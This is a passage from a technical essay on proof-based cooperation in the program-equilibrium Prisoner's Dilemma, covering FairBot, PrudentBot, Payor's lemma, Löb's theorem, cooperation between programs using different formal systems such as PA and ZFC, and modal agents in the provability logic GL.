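The last row still involves self-reference. E is a sentence about what Member does, and Member's own code contains E, so writing the program still requires the diagonal lemma or Kleene's recursion theorem. FairBot's proof uses such a construction twice, once to write the program and once to build ψ, and the new proof doesn't need the second use. A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot* suggests that whoever runs the match could give each program its own code as an input. The programmer then wouldn't need to write a quine, but the program would still check a statement about itself.

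The argument from Löb's theorem for two differently written FairBots extends, by the same steps, to n programs, each of which cooperates if it finds a proof that all the others cooperate. The new proof therefore has no special advantage for groups.

The two kinds of program are also more similar than their code suggests. Payor devised a two-player variant that cooperates exactly when PA proves that if its own cooperation is provable, its opponent cooperates. In symbols, A ↔ □(□A → B), where A is its own cooperation and B is its opponent's. He arrived at this rule by imagining that whenever the opponent checks whether he cooperates, the answer is yes. In the discussion of Critch's post, he proved that no opponent can exploit this program.

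His proof starts from the rule, which makes A equivalent to a sentence that begins with a box. By D3, any such sentence is provable if it is true, so A implies □A and, by D3 again, □□A. By the rule, A also implies □(□A → B), which distribution turns into □□A → □B. Together these give A → □B, so the program cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent does. If PA is sound, the opponent then cooperates too. Conversely, any proof of B yields a proof of □A → B, so □B implies A. The variant therefore satisfies A ↔ □B, which is FairBot's rule.

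This derivation uses D3 but not Löb's theorem. Deriving Payor's rule from FairBot's does require the theorem, a point made in an author comment on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026). A follow-up from July 2026 is titled *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot*.

Member is also equivalent to FairBot in a two-player match, but even showing that Member is safe requires Löb's theorem. If Member cooperates, PA proves □E → E, so by Löb's theorem PA proves E, and if PA is sound, everyone cooperates. The three derivability conditions alone can't establish this. They all hold if we again read □x as "x", but □E → E is then trivially true, so Member cooperates with anyone.

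### Critch's reasons for preferring this route

Critch values the proof for two main reasons. It needs no auxiliary sentence like ψ, because the sentence we care about already has the structure that makes it self-proving. It also lets us build unexploitable programs without Löb's theorem. He adds that the whole argument takes about six lines of logic, compared with about eighteen for one that first proves Löb's theorem.

 

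The first reason is the strongest, because every line of Payor's proof is about cooperation and can be said aloud. The second reason holds for the proof of cooperation and for the safety of Payor's two-player variant, but not for the safety of Member. The line count includes a proof of Löb's theorem, which logicians need to give only once. The line count matters more for programs with a limited search, which must fit the whole argument within their limit.

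*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* measures simplicity differently, by how deeply a proof nests imagined situations. At the first level, the program works out what its opponent would do, and at the second, that imagined opponent works out what the program would do. To prove that two programs cooperate, the author assumes that one defects and looks for a contradiction. The contradiction appears at the second level with Payor's rule and at the fourth with FairBot's rule and ψ. The author finds two levels closer to how people reason about each other. Since the two rules are equivalent, Payor's rule simplifies the proof but doesn't change the program's behaviour.

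### An objection to the programs' disposition

The sentence □E → E is true whenever E has no proof. A Member that proved "there is no proof that we all cooperate" would therefore also prove □E → E and cooperate. In the discussion of Critch's post, one reader called this a very unusual property, selfless and self-destructive in most contexts, and asked why any agent would change itself to acquire it.

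Another participant replied that the instruction never takes effect, because PA can't prove that a sentence has no proof. The participant also explained that the condition lets Alice avoid following Bob's reasoning about her reasoning without end. If she sees that Bob's choice depends on what he concludes about her, she can treat his conclusion as something she controls and ask whether he would cooperate if she provably did. The arrow in □A → B is a "poor man's counterfactual" for that question, with the defect that the implication is true whenever □A is false. The participant conceded that the construction may work only because two oddities cancel out.

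The equivalence with FairBot answers the objection more firmly for two players, because a program that cooperates exactly when PA proves its opponent's cooperation is not selfless, however strange its code looks. The objection is stronger against programs with limited searches, because PA can prove that a sentence has no proof up to a given length by checking every candidate. A Member whose code referred only to short proofs of E, but which could search through much longer ones, might prove that no short proof exists and cooperate with DefectBot. In the same discussion, Critch outlined a version of the lemma for proofs of limited length, but said that he hadn't yet worked out the calculations precisely. Payor (2023) then gave five closely related constructions in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*.

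### Replacing proof with probability

Much of the later work is about whether the lemma still holds if □x means "x is probable" instead of "x is provable". Demski explains why Löb's theorem can't carry over. The theorem implies that PA proves its own reliability about x only if it proves x, whereas a person can be confident that their estimate for x is accurate and still think x is unlikely.

Demski's *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023) gave the first such version. Let □x mean that x has a probability above some fixed threshold, such as 0.9. The box then no longer distributes over every implication. For example, if x and x → y each have probability 0.92, both pass the threshold, but y may have a probability of only 0.84. Payor's proof still works because line 2 distributes the box only over line 1, which is a theorem. That step only requires y to be at least as probable as x whenever the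 system proves x → y. This weaker rule isn't enough for the proof of Löb's theorem, which has to distribute the box over □ψ → p before that implication has been proved.

Demski derived the lemma from the assumptions that theorems have probability 1 and that a sentence is never more probable than one it provably implies. The system must also be able to prove these facts about its own probabilities. Assigning probability 1 to every sentence satisfies both assumptions, but that assignment is useless. Demski didn't prove that the assumptions are consistent with the ordinary laws of probability, and they could be inconsistent because sentences in such a system can describe their own probabilities.

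Kumar tried to close this gap with a logic, known to be consistent, that Paul Christiano had proposed in 2012. In Kumar's version, each program has its own threshold, and the group cooperates if its confidence passes the strictest one. But the argument assumes that a sentence has probability 1 exactly when it is provable. Demski gave a counterexample, a sentence stating that its own probability is below 1. Christiano's logic gives this sentence probability 1, though it is neither true nor provable. Kumar later called the post's framing somewhat confused but stood by some of its core intuitions.

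The proof of the probabilistic lemma therefore relies on assumptions that nobody in this exchange showed to be jointly consistent. In 2025 Demski still had no general decision procedure based on the lemma, and GreaterWrong's *Payor's Lemma*, a reference page last edited in May 2026, describes a probabilistic generalisation only as possible.

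## Cooperation between programs that use different formal systems

In the arguments so far, both FairBots search for proofs in PA, but two programmers who write FairBots independently may choose different axioms. Slepnev allowed for this in *AI cooperation in practice*, where the two programs may use different proof systems, for example because humans wrote one and extraterrestrials wrote the other. Barasz and colleagues give a condition under which FairBots with different systems still cooperate, and even some systems that contradict each other meet it.

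### A common base

FairBot₁ searches for proofs in a system S₁, and FairBot₂ searches in a system S₂. The notation □₁p means "S₁ proves p", and □₂p means "S₂ proves p". As before, A and B are the sentences [FairBot₁(FairBot₂) = C] and [FairBot₂(FairBot₁) = C]. FairBot₁ cooperates if S₁ proves B, and FairBot₂ cooperates if S₂ proves A.

Löb's theorem is about provability in one system, so it doesn't apply directly to two moves that depend on different systems. Barasz and colleagues therefore bring in another system S, a common base for S₁ and S₂. It has to meet three requirements:

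- **Löb's theorem holds for S.** The diagonal lemma and the derivability conditions D1 to D3 ensure this.
- **S proves how both programs work.** It proves □₁B → A and □₂A → B.
- **S₁ and S₂ include S, and S proves that they do.** Both systems prove whatever S proves, and S itself proves □B → □₁B and □A → □₂A.

If □ means provability in S, then S proves every line of this table:

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
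|---|---|---|
| 1 | (□₁B → A) ∧ (□₂A → B) | the code of the two programs |
| 2 | (□B → □₁B) ∧ (□A → □₂A) | S proves that S₁ and S₂ include it |
| 3 | (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B) | lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B) | D1 and D2 |
| 5 | □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B) | lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | A ∧ B | Löb's theorem applied to line 5 |

So S proves that both programs cooperate. Since S₁ and S₂ prove whatever S proves, S₁ proves B and S₂ proves A. Both searches succeed, so both programs cooperate.

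Neither FairBot searches for proofs in S, and neither programmer needs to have thought of S. S₁ also does not have to prove that S₂ is consistent, because FairBot₁ needs a proof of what FairBot₂ does, which depends on what S₂ proves and not on whether those theorems are true.

Slepnev handled two formal systems differently, by replacing "I prove" with "we both prove" throughout his argument for a single program. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* uses the same kind of joint provability for its three programs.

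### PA and set theory

The case of PA and set theory follows from Barasz and colleagues' condition, though they don't work it out. Let S₁ be PA and let S₂ be ZFC, the standard axiom system for set theory. ZFC's language mentions only sets and membership, so sentences about numbers need a translation. The usual one represents each number by the set of all smaller numbers, so 0 is the empty set. FairBot₂ therefore searches for a ZFC proof of the translation of A, and □₂A means that such a proof exists. ZFC proves the translation of every theorem of PA.

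PA can be the common base. It can describe FairBot₂'s search, because a computer can check whether a text is a ZFC proof, and PA can express any such check as a claim about numbers. PA can also prove that ZFC includes PA. A mechanical procedure turns any PA proof into a ZFC proof by translating each line and inserting a ZFC proof of each translated axiom, and PA can prove that this procedure works. The table then applies, and the two FairBots cooperate.

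FairBot₁ doesn't need to assume any of ZFC's axioms about infinite sets, because it only has to reason about them as strings of symbols. The argument also doesn't rely on ZFC being able to prove that PA is consistent, or on PA being unable to prove that ZFC is.

The same reasoning covers any two systems that add axioms to PA, as long as a computer can recognise the axioms. Any proof in PA is then also a proof in both systems, and PA can prove this.

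### Axioms that contradict each other

Two FairBots can cooperate even if the axioms their systems add to a common base contradict each other. Barasz and colleagues give the example of one FairBot that uses PA+1, which adds the axiom Con(PA) ("PA is consistent") to PA, and another that uses PA+¬Con(PA), which adds the negation of that axiom. Each system is consistent if PA is sound. The two FairBots cooperate because both systems extend PA.

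The contradiction does not affect the argument because the argument uses neither extra axiom. The two systems share exactly the theorems of PA. If PA+1 proves p, then PA proves "if PA is consistent, p". If PA+¬Con(PA) also proves p, then PA proves "if PA is inconsistent, p". One of these two conditions must hold, so PA proves p.

For this pair we can also derive cooperation without Löb's theorem. Let S₁ be PA+1 and S₂ be PA+¬Con(PA).

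1. S₂ proves that PA is inconsistent. It therefore also proves that PA+1, which includes PA, is inconsistent.
2. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so S₂ proves that PA+1 proves B. By FairBot₁'s code, S₂ then proves A.
3. FairBot₂ finds this proof and cooperates.
4. PA can check the proof that FairBot₂ found, so PA proves B, and so does PA+1. FairBot₁ therefore cooperates too.

FairBot₂ cooperates here because it finds a proof that FairBot₁ cooperates. The proof relies on a false axiom, but its conclusion happens to be true. Against other opponents, the same axiom leads to false conclusions. For example, S₂ proves that a FairBot using PA cooperates with DefectBot, but that FairBot actually defects.

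Adding a true axiom can also change what a FairBot does against other opponents. *Is there only one FairBot* asks whether every program of a certain simple kind that cooperates with itself and is unexploitable is equivalent to FairBot. A commenter gives the FairBot that uses PA+1 as one of several counterexamples. It acts differently from the FairBot that uses PA against an opponent that cooperates exactly when PA is consistent. PA+1 proves that this opponent cooperates, so the FairBot using PA+1 cooperates and gets 2. PA can't prove it, so the FairBot using PA defects and gets 3.

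This example conflicts with Slepnev's claim, in the comments on his post, that a stronger proof system can never make a player worse off against the same opponent. The claim holds when the opponent is another FairBot and both systems extend PA, since extra axioms leave the payoff at 2. It fails when the stronger system proves that an opponent cooperates and that opponent would have cooperated anyway.

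### Where the argument fails

A common base may not exist if one of the systems is very weak. Slepnev wrote that almost all proof systems people use have the properties his argument needs, apart from some extremely weak ones. A reader added that the system must be rich enough to describe a program's steps.

As an extreme case, suppose S₁ is PA and S₂ has the rules of logic but no axioms about numbers. The sentence A is a claim about numbers that logic alone doesn't settle, so S₂ doesn't prove it and FairBot₂ defects. B is then false, so if PA is sound, it doesn't prove B, and FairBot₁ defects as well.

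Programs can sometimes cooperate even when their formal systems have no common base. If S₂ had the single axiom "FairBot₁ cooperates", FairBot₂ would find its proof at once and cooperate, and this would be provable in PA. But such a program is really a CooperateBot, at least in this match.

The argument can also fail when both programs use PA, because PA may be unable to prove how one of them works. Suppose FairBot₁ ignores a proof that its opponent cooperates if there is a shorter proof that the opponent defects. If PA is consistent, this rule never changes FairBot₁'s move. But PA can't prove its own consistency, so it can't rule out that there is a proof of B and a shorter proof of its negation, in which case FairBot₁ would defect. PA therefore can't get □₁B → A directly from the code, and the argument stops at line 1 without settling the match.

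#### Misreading the other program's moves

A program must also interpret its opponent's output correctly. Suppose FairBot₁ and FairBot₂ both use PA, but FairBot₁ takes an output of 1 to mean cooperation, while FairBot₂ outputs 1 to defect and 0 to cooperate. The referee understands both conventions, and FairBot₂ interprets FairBot₁'s output correctly.

FairBot₁ now searches for a proof that FairBot₂ outputs 1, which is really a proof that FairBot₂ defects. FairBot₂ defects only if PA has no proof of A. If PA is consistent, it never proves that a sentence has no proof, so FairBot₁ finds no proof and defects. If PA is sound, FairBot₂ finds no proof that FairBot₁ cooperates, so it defects too.

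The mistake does more harm against a DefectBot that uses FairBot₂'s convention. FairBot₁ proves that this DefectBot outputs 1, treats that output as cooperation, and cooperates. Its payoff is 0, even though PA is sound and the sentence it proved is true.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* describes a formal system that doesn't specify which of the numbers 0 and 1 represents C and which represents D. It has a constant for each move and an axiom that one constant equals 0 and the other equals 1. Its programs can still prove facts about each other's moves, because the terms that name programs contain the same constants. If the constants swap values, the program that a term names changes along with the numbers for the moves, so "CooperateBot plays C" remains true.

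If each program were named by a fixed number instead, a program's output would be C under one reading of the constants and D under the other. The system proves only what holds under both readings, so it could never prove that any program cooperates. A FairBot using it would defect against everyone, including CooperateBot and a copy of itself.

### Cooperation doesn't require consistency

The common-base argument does not require S₁ or S₂ to be sound, or even consistent. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) assumes soundness in the last step of its proof that two FairBots cooperate, but that step needs only FairBot's code, as it did when both programs used PA.

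Two FairBots can cooperate even if one uses an inconsistent formal system. If S₁ is inconsistent, it proves every sentence, so FairBot₁ cooperates with every opponent. A FairBot using PA can verify this and cooperates in return. But FairBot₁ also cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0.

Safety therefore needs an assumption that cooperation doesn't. This assumption concerns only the system that FairBot₁ itself uses, so its opponent's system doesn't affect its safety. Barasz and colleagues assume in their paper that FairBot₁'s system is sound, but in a forum post about the paper they require only that it be consistent. Whether consistency is enough depends on whether the opponent always halts.

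### A consistent system that makes FairBot exploitable

Let T be PA+¬Con(PA), and consider the program introduced earlier that searches for a contradiction in PA:

```
Seeker(opponent):
    for each text, in order of length:
        if the text is a PA proof of 0 = 1 then return C
```

A FairBot that uses T cooperates with Seeker, which never cooperates, even though T is consistent. PA proves that Seeker cooperates if PA is inconsistent, because Seeker's search would then succeed. T includes PA and has "PA is inconsistent" as an axiom, so T proves that Seeker cooperates, and FairBot finds this proof. Barasz and colleagues don't give an example of what happens without soundness, but this one follows from the definitions.

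Seeker never returns a move, so the result depends on how the rules treat a program that runs forever. If players are formulas, as in the paper, Seeker counts as defecting and gets 3, while FairBot gets 0. A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot* suggests letting the match organiser choose a move for a program that doesn't halt. FairBot would then be safe only if the organiser chose C.

A limit on FairBot's own search wouldn't protect it, because the proof in T is short. If PA is sound, a FairBot using PA finds no proof that Seeker cooperates, so it defects and gets 1. This is another exception to Slepnev's claim about stronger proof systems, since T proves everything that PA proves and more.

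The same system led a reader of Slepnev's post to ask in what sense PA's consistency is true if we can add "PA is inconsistent" to PA without contradiction. Slepnev replied that a real inconsistency would require an actual proof of something like 1 + 1 = 3, which one could write down as a number. Seeker searches for such a number but will never find one, even though T proves that one exists.

FairBot's system does not need to be fully sound when its opponents are programs rather than arbitrary formulas. As with Levine's weaker assumption, it is enough that the system never falsely proves that a computation finishes with a given output, a property called Σ₁-soundness. This property is also necessary if the system includes PA. If the system falsely proves that some search succeeds, an opponent can run that search and cooperate only if it succeeds. FairBot will cooperate with this opponent,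 which never cooperates in return. Barasz and colleagues' assumption of full soundness suits their version of the game because formulas in general can express more complicated claims than "this search succeeds".

### Why consistency is enough against programs that halt

FairBot can safely use any consistent system that includes PA against an opponent that always halts. PA can verify the opponent's finished computation, so such a system can't prove that the opponent makes the opposite move.

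This protects even the FairBot that uses T. Suppose Seeker must stop and defect after checking every text of up to N characters. PA can verify the whole search, so it proves that this limited Seeker finds nothing and defects. T proves the same, so FairBot defects. T still proves that PA has a contradiction somewhere, but for each N it also proves that the contradiction is longer than N characters. No single one of these statements rules out a longer contradiction, so T remains consistent.

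Critch's version of FairBot defects when its proof search reaches the limit, so it always halts. Two such programs can't exploit each other if both systems are consistent and include PA, even if one or both are unsound. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* derives the safety of its version from soundness, but all of its programs halt, so consistency would be enough there too.

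The system must be consistent, though, even for proofs too long for FairBot to find. Suppose we add to PA the false axiom "PA has a contradiction of at most N characters". The new system is inconsistent, because PA can refute the axiom by checking every text up to that length. But if N is large enough, every proof of a contradiction in the new system will be longer than FairBot's limit. FairBot can then find a short proof that the limited Seeker cooperates, so it cooperates. Seeker finishes its search, finds no contradiction, and defects.

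## Proving that an opponent would defect takes a stronger system

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and earns its owner 2, although defecting would have earned 3 at no risk. LaVictoire and colleagues count this as a defect, because CooperateBot would have cooperated anyway. A programmer could add a line that makes FairBot defect whenever the opponent's text is CooperateBot's, but one extra comment in CooperateBot's code would get around it, as happens with CliqueBot. A more robust test has to look at what the opponent does. PrudentBot, the second program that Barasz and colleagues introduced, tests how the opponent treats DefectBot:

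```
PrudentBot(opponent):
    if PA proves [opponent(PrudentBot) = C]
       and PA+1 proves [opponent(DefectBot) = D] then return C
    else return D
```

The first test is the same as FairBot's, so PrudentBot is also unexploitable if PA is sound. The second test can only turn cooperation into defection, so it adds no risk of exploitation. It is meant to identify opponents that cooperate even with a program that gives them nothing in return.

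### Why the second test uses PA+1

Suppose the opponent is FairBot. PrudentBot ought to cooperate, since FairBot won't cooperate with a program that defects. To pass the second test, there must be a proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot. It does defect, but only because it searches for a PA proof of [DefectBot(FairBot) = C] and finds none. PA can refute that sentence, so a proof of it exists only if PA is inconsistent. Arbital's *Modal combat* accordingly reduces the match to

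[FairBot(DefectBot) = C] ↔ □⊥.

PA proves this equivalence, so to prove that FairBot defects, it would have to prove ¬□⊥, its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so it proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot in a few lines. PA can't prove that conclusion, but it can prove that PA+1 proves it. A proof in PA+1 is a finite text, and PA can check it without accepting the extra axiom, just as it could check proofs in set theory. More precisely, PA+1 proves a sentence q exactly when PA proves "if PA is consistent, then q". PrudentBot's rule can therefore be written with PA's box alone:

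[PrudentBot(X) = C] ↔ □[X(PrudentBot) = C] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → [X(DefectBot) = D]).

### PrudentBot's four matches

The table gives the result of each test and the weakest system that proves PrudentBot's move. PA+2 is PA+1 plus the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and each later system PA+n is built the same way from the one before it.

| Opponent | Test in PA | Test in PA+1 | PrudentBot | Opponent's move | PrudentBot's move is provable in |
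|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | fails | passes | D | D | PA+1 |
| CooperateBot | passes | fails | D | C | PA+2 |
| FairBot | passes | passes | C | C | PA |
| PrudentBot | passes | passes | C | C | PA |

Against DefectBot, PrudentBot's first test could succeed only if PA were inconsistent, because PA proves that DefectBot defects. PA+1 assumes that PA is consistent, so it proves that PrudentBot defects. The second test succeeds because DefectBot defects against a copy of itself, but PrudentBot cooperates only if both tests succeed.

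Against CooperateBot, PrudentBot's first test succeeds, but the second needs a PA+1 proof that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. PA already proves the opposite, so such a proof exists only if PA+1 is inconsistent. PA+1 can't rule out that inconsistency, because Gödel's theorem applies to it as well, but PA+2 can. PrudentBot defects, and its owner gets 3. The outcome is provable only in PA+2, which doesn't affect this match because CooperateBot doesn't search for proofs. It would matter to a third program whose move depended on how PrudentBot treats CooperateBot.

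**FairBot.** Let A be [PrudentBot(FairBot) = C] and B be [FairBot(PrudentBot) = C]. PA proves every line:

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | PA+1 proves [FairBot(DefectBot) = D] | PA checks the proof |
| 2 | □B → A | PrudentBot's code and line 1 |
| 3 | □A → B | FairBot's code |
| 4 | A ∧ B | lines 2 and 3, as for two FairBots |

Line 1 shows that the second test is passed, so in this match PrudentBot follows the same rule as FairBot. Lines 2 and 3 are then the same two implications that led two differently written FairBots to cooperate.

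When PrudentBot plays its copy, the second test needs a PA+1 proof that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, which the first match supplied. PA can check that proof, so in PA the condition for cooperation reduces to Henkin's equivalence, p ↔ □p, where p is the sentence "PrudentBot cooperates with its copy". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves p. Using the first match isn't circular, because PrudentBot's move against DefectBot doesn't depend on how it treats its own copy.

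Two PrudentBots form a program equilibrium, as do a PrudentBot and a FairBot. In each case both players get 2, and no program can get 3 from an unexploitable opponent.

LaVictoire had earlier proposed a program called Masquerade, which met almost all the same requirements but didn't cooperate with the original FairBot. In the forum post announcing the paper, LaVictoire recalled that the group found nothing better until two of them had written software to compute the result of a match from the programs' logical formulas.

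### What happens when both tests use PA

Barasz and colleagues warn that PrudentBot can no longer cooperate with itself if both tests use the same system. The version that runs both tests in PA, here called the PA-only PrudentBot, still defects against CooperateBot and DefectBot, but the outcomes of two other matches change.

To cooperate with FairBot, the PA-only PrudentBot needs a PA proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot. If PA is consistent, no such proof exists, so this version of PrudentBot defects. FairBot searches for a proof that this version cooperates, but if PA is sound, there is none, so FairBot defects too.

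To cooperate with a copy of itself, the PA-only PrudentBot needs a PA proof that the copy defects against DefectBot. The copy does defect against DefectBot, because its first test fails, but PA can't prove that the test fails. Both copies therefore defect against each other. A Löbian argument doesn't help, because the missing proof is about how the copy plays against DefectBot.

| Owner's payoff against | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | Its own copy |
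|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PA-only PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The PA-only PrudentBot fails in more than these two matches. It defects against every program that, like FairBot, examines an opponent only by searching for proofs about its moves. To cooperate, it needs PA to prove that the other program cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot. One participant in the discussion of LaVictoire's post pointed out that PA can't prove that a program of this kind cooperates with one opponent and defects against another. If PA were inconsistent, every search would succeed, so the program would make the same move against everyone. PA can prove this conditional. If it also proved that the program makes different moves against two opponents, it would have proved its own consistency.

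It does cooperate with some programs outside the kind, such as one that defects if the opponent's text is exactly DefectBot's and otherwise cooperates. PA can prove both moves by comparing texts, without relying on a failed search.

Another reader suggested dropping DefectBot. The program would first search PA for a proof that it defects and its opponent cooperates, and defect if it found one. Otherwise it would run FairBot's test. This runs into the same difficulty. FairBot cooperates only if it finds a PA proof that the new program cooperates, and such a proof would have to show that the first search fails. So FairBot defects, and the new program does too. Barasz and colleagues also proved, more generally, that a program of this kind can't cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot unless it tests how its opponent treats some third program.

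### Raising the second test above PA+1

PrudentBot defects against some programs that would have cooperated with it. One example is a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 instead of PA. This FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA+1 has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that no such proof exists amounts to proving that PA+1 is consistent, which only PA+2 and the systems above it can do. PrudentBot's second test therefore fails, and both programs defect, although an ordinary FairBot and the PA+1 version would have cooperated with each other.

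Running the second test in PA+2 solves this. PA can then check that the test succeeds, and the argument in the FairBot match holds with PA as the common base. Similarly, a second test in PA+n works for FairBots that use any system in the tower below PA+n.

The same consideration applies when PrudentBots of different strengths play each other. Let Prudent(m, n) be the version that runs its first test in PA+m and its second in PA+n, so the original is Prudent(0, 1). Prudent(m, n) defects against DefectBot because PA+m is consistent, and PA+(m+1) can prove that it defects, but PA+m cannot. Hence Prudent(m, n) and Prudent(m′, n′) cooperate with each other if and only if n is greater than m′ and n′ is greater than m. In the forum discussion, one author first answered that PrudentBots of different strengths always cooperate, then corrected this to the condition above.

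By this condition, Prudent(0, 1) and Prudent(1, 2) defect against each other, because the first program's second test would need PA+1 to prove its own consistency. Prudent(0, 100) cooperates with both of them, and with Prudent(99, 1000). The best design runs the second test in a strong system and the first in a weak one, so that other programs can easily verify that it defects against DefectBot.

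Using a stronger system for the second test doesn't make PrudentBot exploitable, because it still cooperates only if it finds a PA proof that its opponent does. Even an inconsistent system would be safe here, since the second test would then always succeed and PrudentBot would behave like FairBot, losing a point against CooperateBot but never cooperating with a defector. The first test needs a sound system, because an unsound one could lead PrudentBot to cooperate with an opponent that defects.

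The author who corrected the condition saw no simple downside to a high n, but it can have a small disadvantage. Suppose a program cooperates with exactly those opponents that PA+1 proves cooperate with the ordinary FairBot. It cooperates with PrudentBot whatever PrudentBot does in their own match. The original PrudentBot can't prove that this program defects against DefectBot, so it defects and gets 3, while a version using PA+2 can prove it, cooperates and gets 2. Someone would have to write such an opponent on purpose, whereas programmers working independently could easily write FairBots that use different systems. A reader proposed going further by running the second test in set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. The reply was that this would be even better in practice, but that the paper's kind of provability logic couldn't express it.

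### Should a program exploit CooperateBot?

Philosophers disagreed about whether to cooperate with unconditional cooperators before anyone had written FairBot. David Gauthier defended "constrained maximization", the policy of cooperating if the other player would cooperate in return, which means cooperating with unconditional cooperators too. Danielson (1992), in *Artificial Morality*, built on Gauthier's work, using programs that competed in tournaments of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. His "reciprocal cooperator" defects against players that would cooperate regardless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that Danielson could build only approximations of the two policies, and that they do equally well against their own copies, against each other and against unconditional defectors. The reciprocal cooperator does better against an unconditional cooperator,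 just as PrudentBot does better than FairBot.

Barasz and colleagues consider the objection that FairBot's cooperating with a program that always cooperates might be a merit. They think this appeals to us because we imagine the program as a person, and they give a deliberately silly example to counter it. You have a cold and must decide whether to go out. You would rather stay at home and infect nobody, but the virus could mutate and put you in hospital, where it would have a small chance of starting a full outbreak. Going out spreads the virus, so that is your cooperative move, and staying mild is the virus's. With suitable payoffs this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The virus acts as a CooperateBot, because it stays mild whatever you do, but nobody would feel obliged to cooperate in return by going out and infecting their friends.

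Barasz and colleagues argue that the world doesn't label which things are agents, and that almost anything can be cast as a CooperateBot if you take a broad enough view of what might have happened. In his forum post, LaVictoire adds that a program shouldn't make concessions to "rocks that happened not to fall on them". Barasz and colleagues allow two exceptions. If the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, negotiating with it might make sense. If you cared about the virus as much as about your friends' health, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

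I find the second exception enough to dispose of the moral case for FairBot, at least within this game.

The payoffs are supposed to include everything the players care about, so an owner who would regret exploiting a trusting opponent should have entered a number below 3 for that outcome.

The strategic case for cooperating with CooperateBot is stronger, because other programs can see from a player's code how it treats CooperateBot. A commenter on LaVictoire's post described a series of "pseudo tit-for-tat" programs. Number 0 is CooperateBot, and each later program works out what its opponent would do against the previous one and makes the same move. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, so number 1 cooperates with FairBot. PA can prove this, so FairBot cooperates in return, and the same happens with every later program. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so number 1 defects against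 PrudentBot, and every later match ends in mutual defection.

With the payoffs used here, PrudentBot gains one point over FairBot against each CooperateBot and loses one against each later program in the series. Which program does better therefore depends on which opponents are more common. One participant in the discussion accepted this but still favoured PrudentBot, arguing that CooperateBots occur naturally and these imitators don't. Another said the ratio of CooperateBots to imitators was an empirical question.

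A commenter made a further argument against leniency, based on a population in which programs that earn more leave more copies. Among FairBots, a CooperateBot earns 2 in every match, just as a FairBot does, so CooperateBots can become common by chance. If they make up a share c of the population, a rare DefectBot earns 3c + (1 − c), or 1 + 2c, on average. This exceeds FairBot's 2 once c is above one half. DefectBots then spread, and the commenter expected the population to end in mutual defection.

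The same commenter thought that starting with PrudentBots would be no better, because they could drift into FairBots first. This can happen while there are no CooperateBots, because PrudentBots and FairBots then both earn 2. But if CooperateBots appear and make up a share c of the population while PrudentBots make up a share p, CooperateBots average 2 − 2p, FairBots 2 and PrudentBots 2 + c. Selection then favours PrudentBots and works against CooperateBots, so the drift towards DefectBots can begin only after chance has removed nearly all the PrudentBots.

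## Calculating the outcome of any match between modal agents

So far each match has needed its own argument, but for programs like FairBot and PrudentBot, Barasz and colleagues also use a mechanical method from provability logic. It describes each program with a short formula, then fills in a table of truth values to find the outcome without searching for a proof.

### The logic GL

*Gödel–Löb provability logic*, or GL, captures the general laws of what PA can prove. Its formulas contain variables that stand for sentences, the constants ⊤ (true) and ⊥ (false), the usual connectives and the box. They can't mention numbers or programs. GL has three kinds of axiom:

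- every propositional tautology, such as p → p
- □(A → B) → (□A → □B), the distribution principle D2
- □(□A → A) → □A, which is Löb's theorem written as a formula

It also has two rules: from A and A → B we may infer B, and from A we may infer □A.

D3, □A → □□A, isn't on the list because it follows from the rest. Let B be A ∧ □A. If A is true and B is provable, then A is provable, so B is true. GL therefore proves A → (□B → B). Boxing this and distributing gives □A → □(□B → B). By Löb's axiom, □A then implies □B, which implies □□A because □A is part of B.

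If we replace the variables in a theorem of GL with any sentences of arithmetic, and read □ as "PA proves", the result is a theorem of PA. Robert Solovay proved the converse in 1976: if every such replacement turns a formula into a theorem of PA, then GL proves the formula. So GL contains every law about provability in PA that a modal formula can express and PA can prove.

### Modal agents and their rank

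A *modal agent* is a program whose move depends only on what PA can prove about its opponent's moves, either against the program itself or against certain simpler programs. More exactly, X is a modal agent if there are a formula φ and simpler modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ such that, for every opponent Z, PA proves

[X(Z) = C] ↔ φ([Z(X) = C], [Z(Y₁) = C], …, [Z(Yₙ) = C]).

The formula φ must be *fully modalized*, meaning every variable in it is inside a box. For example, □p and ¬□(p → q) are fully modalized, but p ∧ □q isn't, because p is outside the box.

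Each modal agent has a *rank*, which prevents circular definitions. An agent of rank 0 considers only how its opponent treats it. An agent of rank 1 may also consider how its opponent treats agents of rank 0. In general, an agent may refer to other agents only if they have a lower rank. In the table, p means "the opponent cooperates with this program" and q means "the opponent cooperates with DefectBot".

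| Program | Formula | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | ⊤ | 0 |
| DefectBot | ⊥ | 0 |
| FairBot | □p | 0 |
| PrudentBot | □p ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬q) | 1 |

Some programs have rules that also mention their own moves. Examples are Payor's two-player variant and Slepnev's early program, which looks for a proof that the two moves match. Barasz and colleagues proved that any such rule has an equivalent that mentions only the opponent's moves. *Is there only one FairBot* points out that, when rewritten this way, both of these programs have FairBot's formula.

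### Why every match has exactly one outcome

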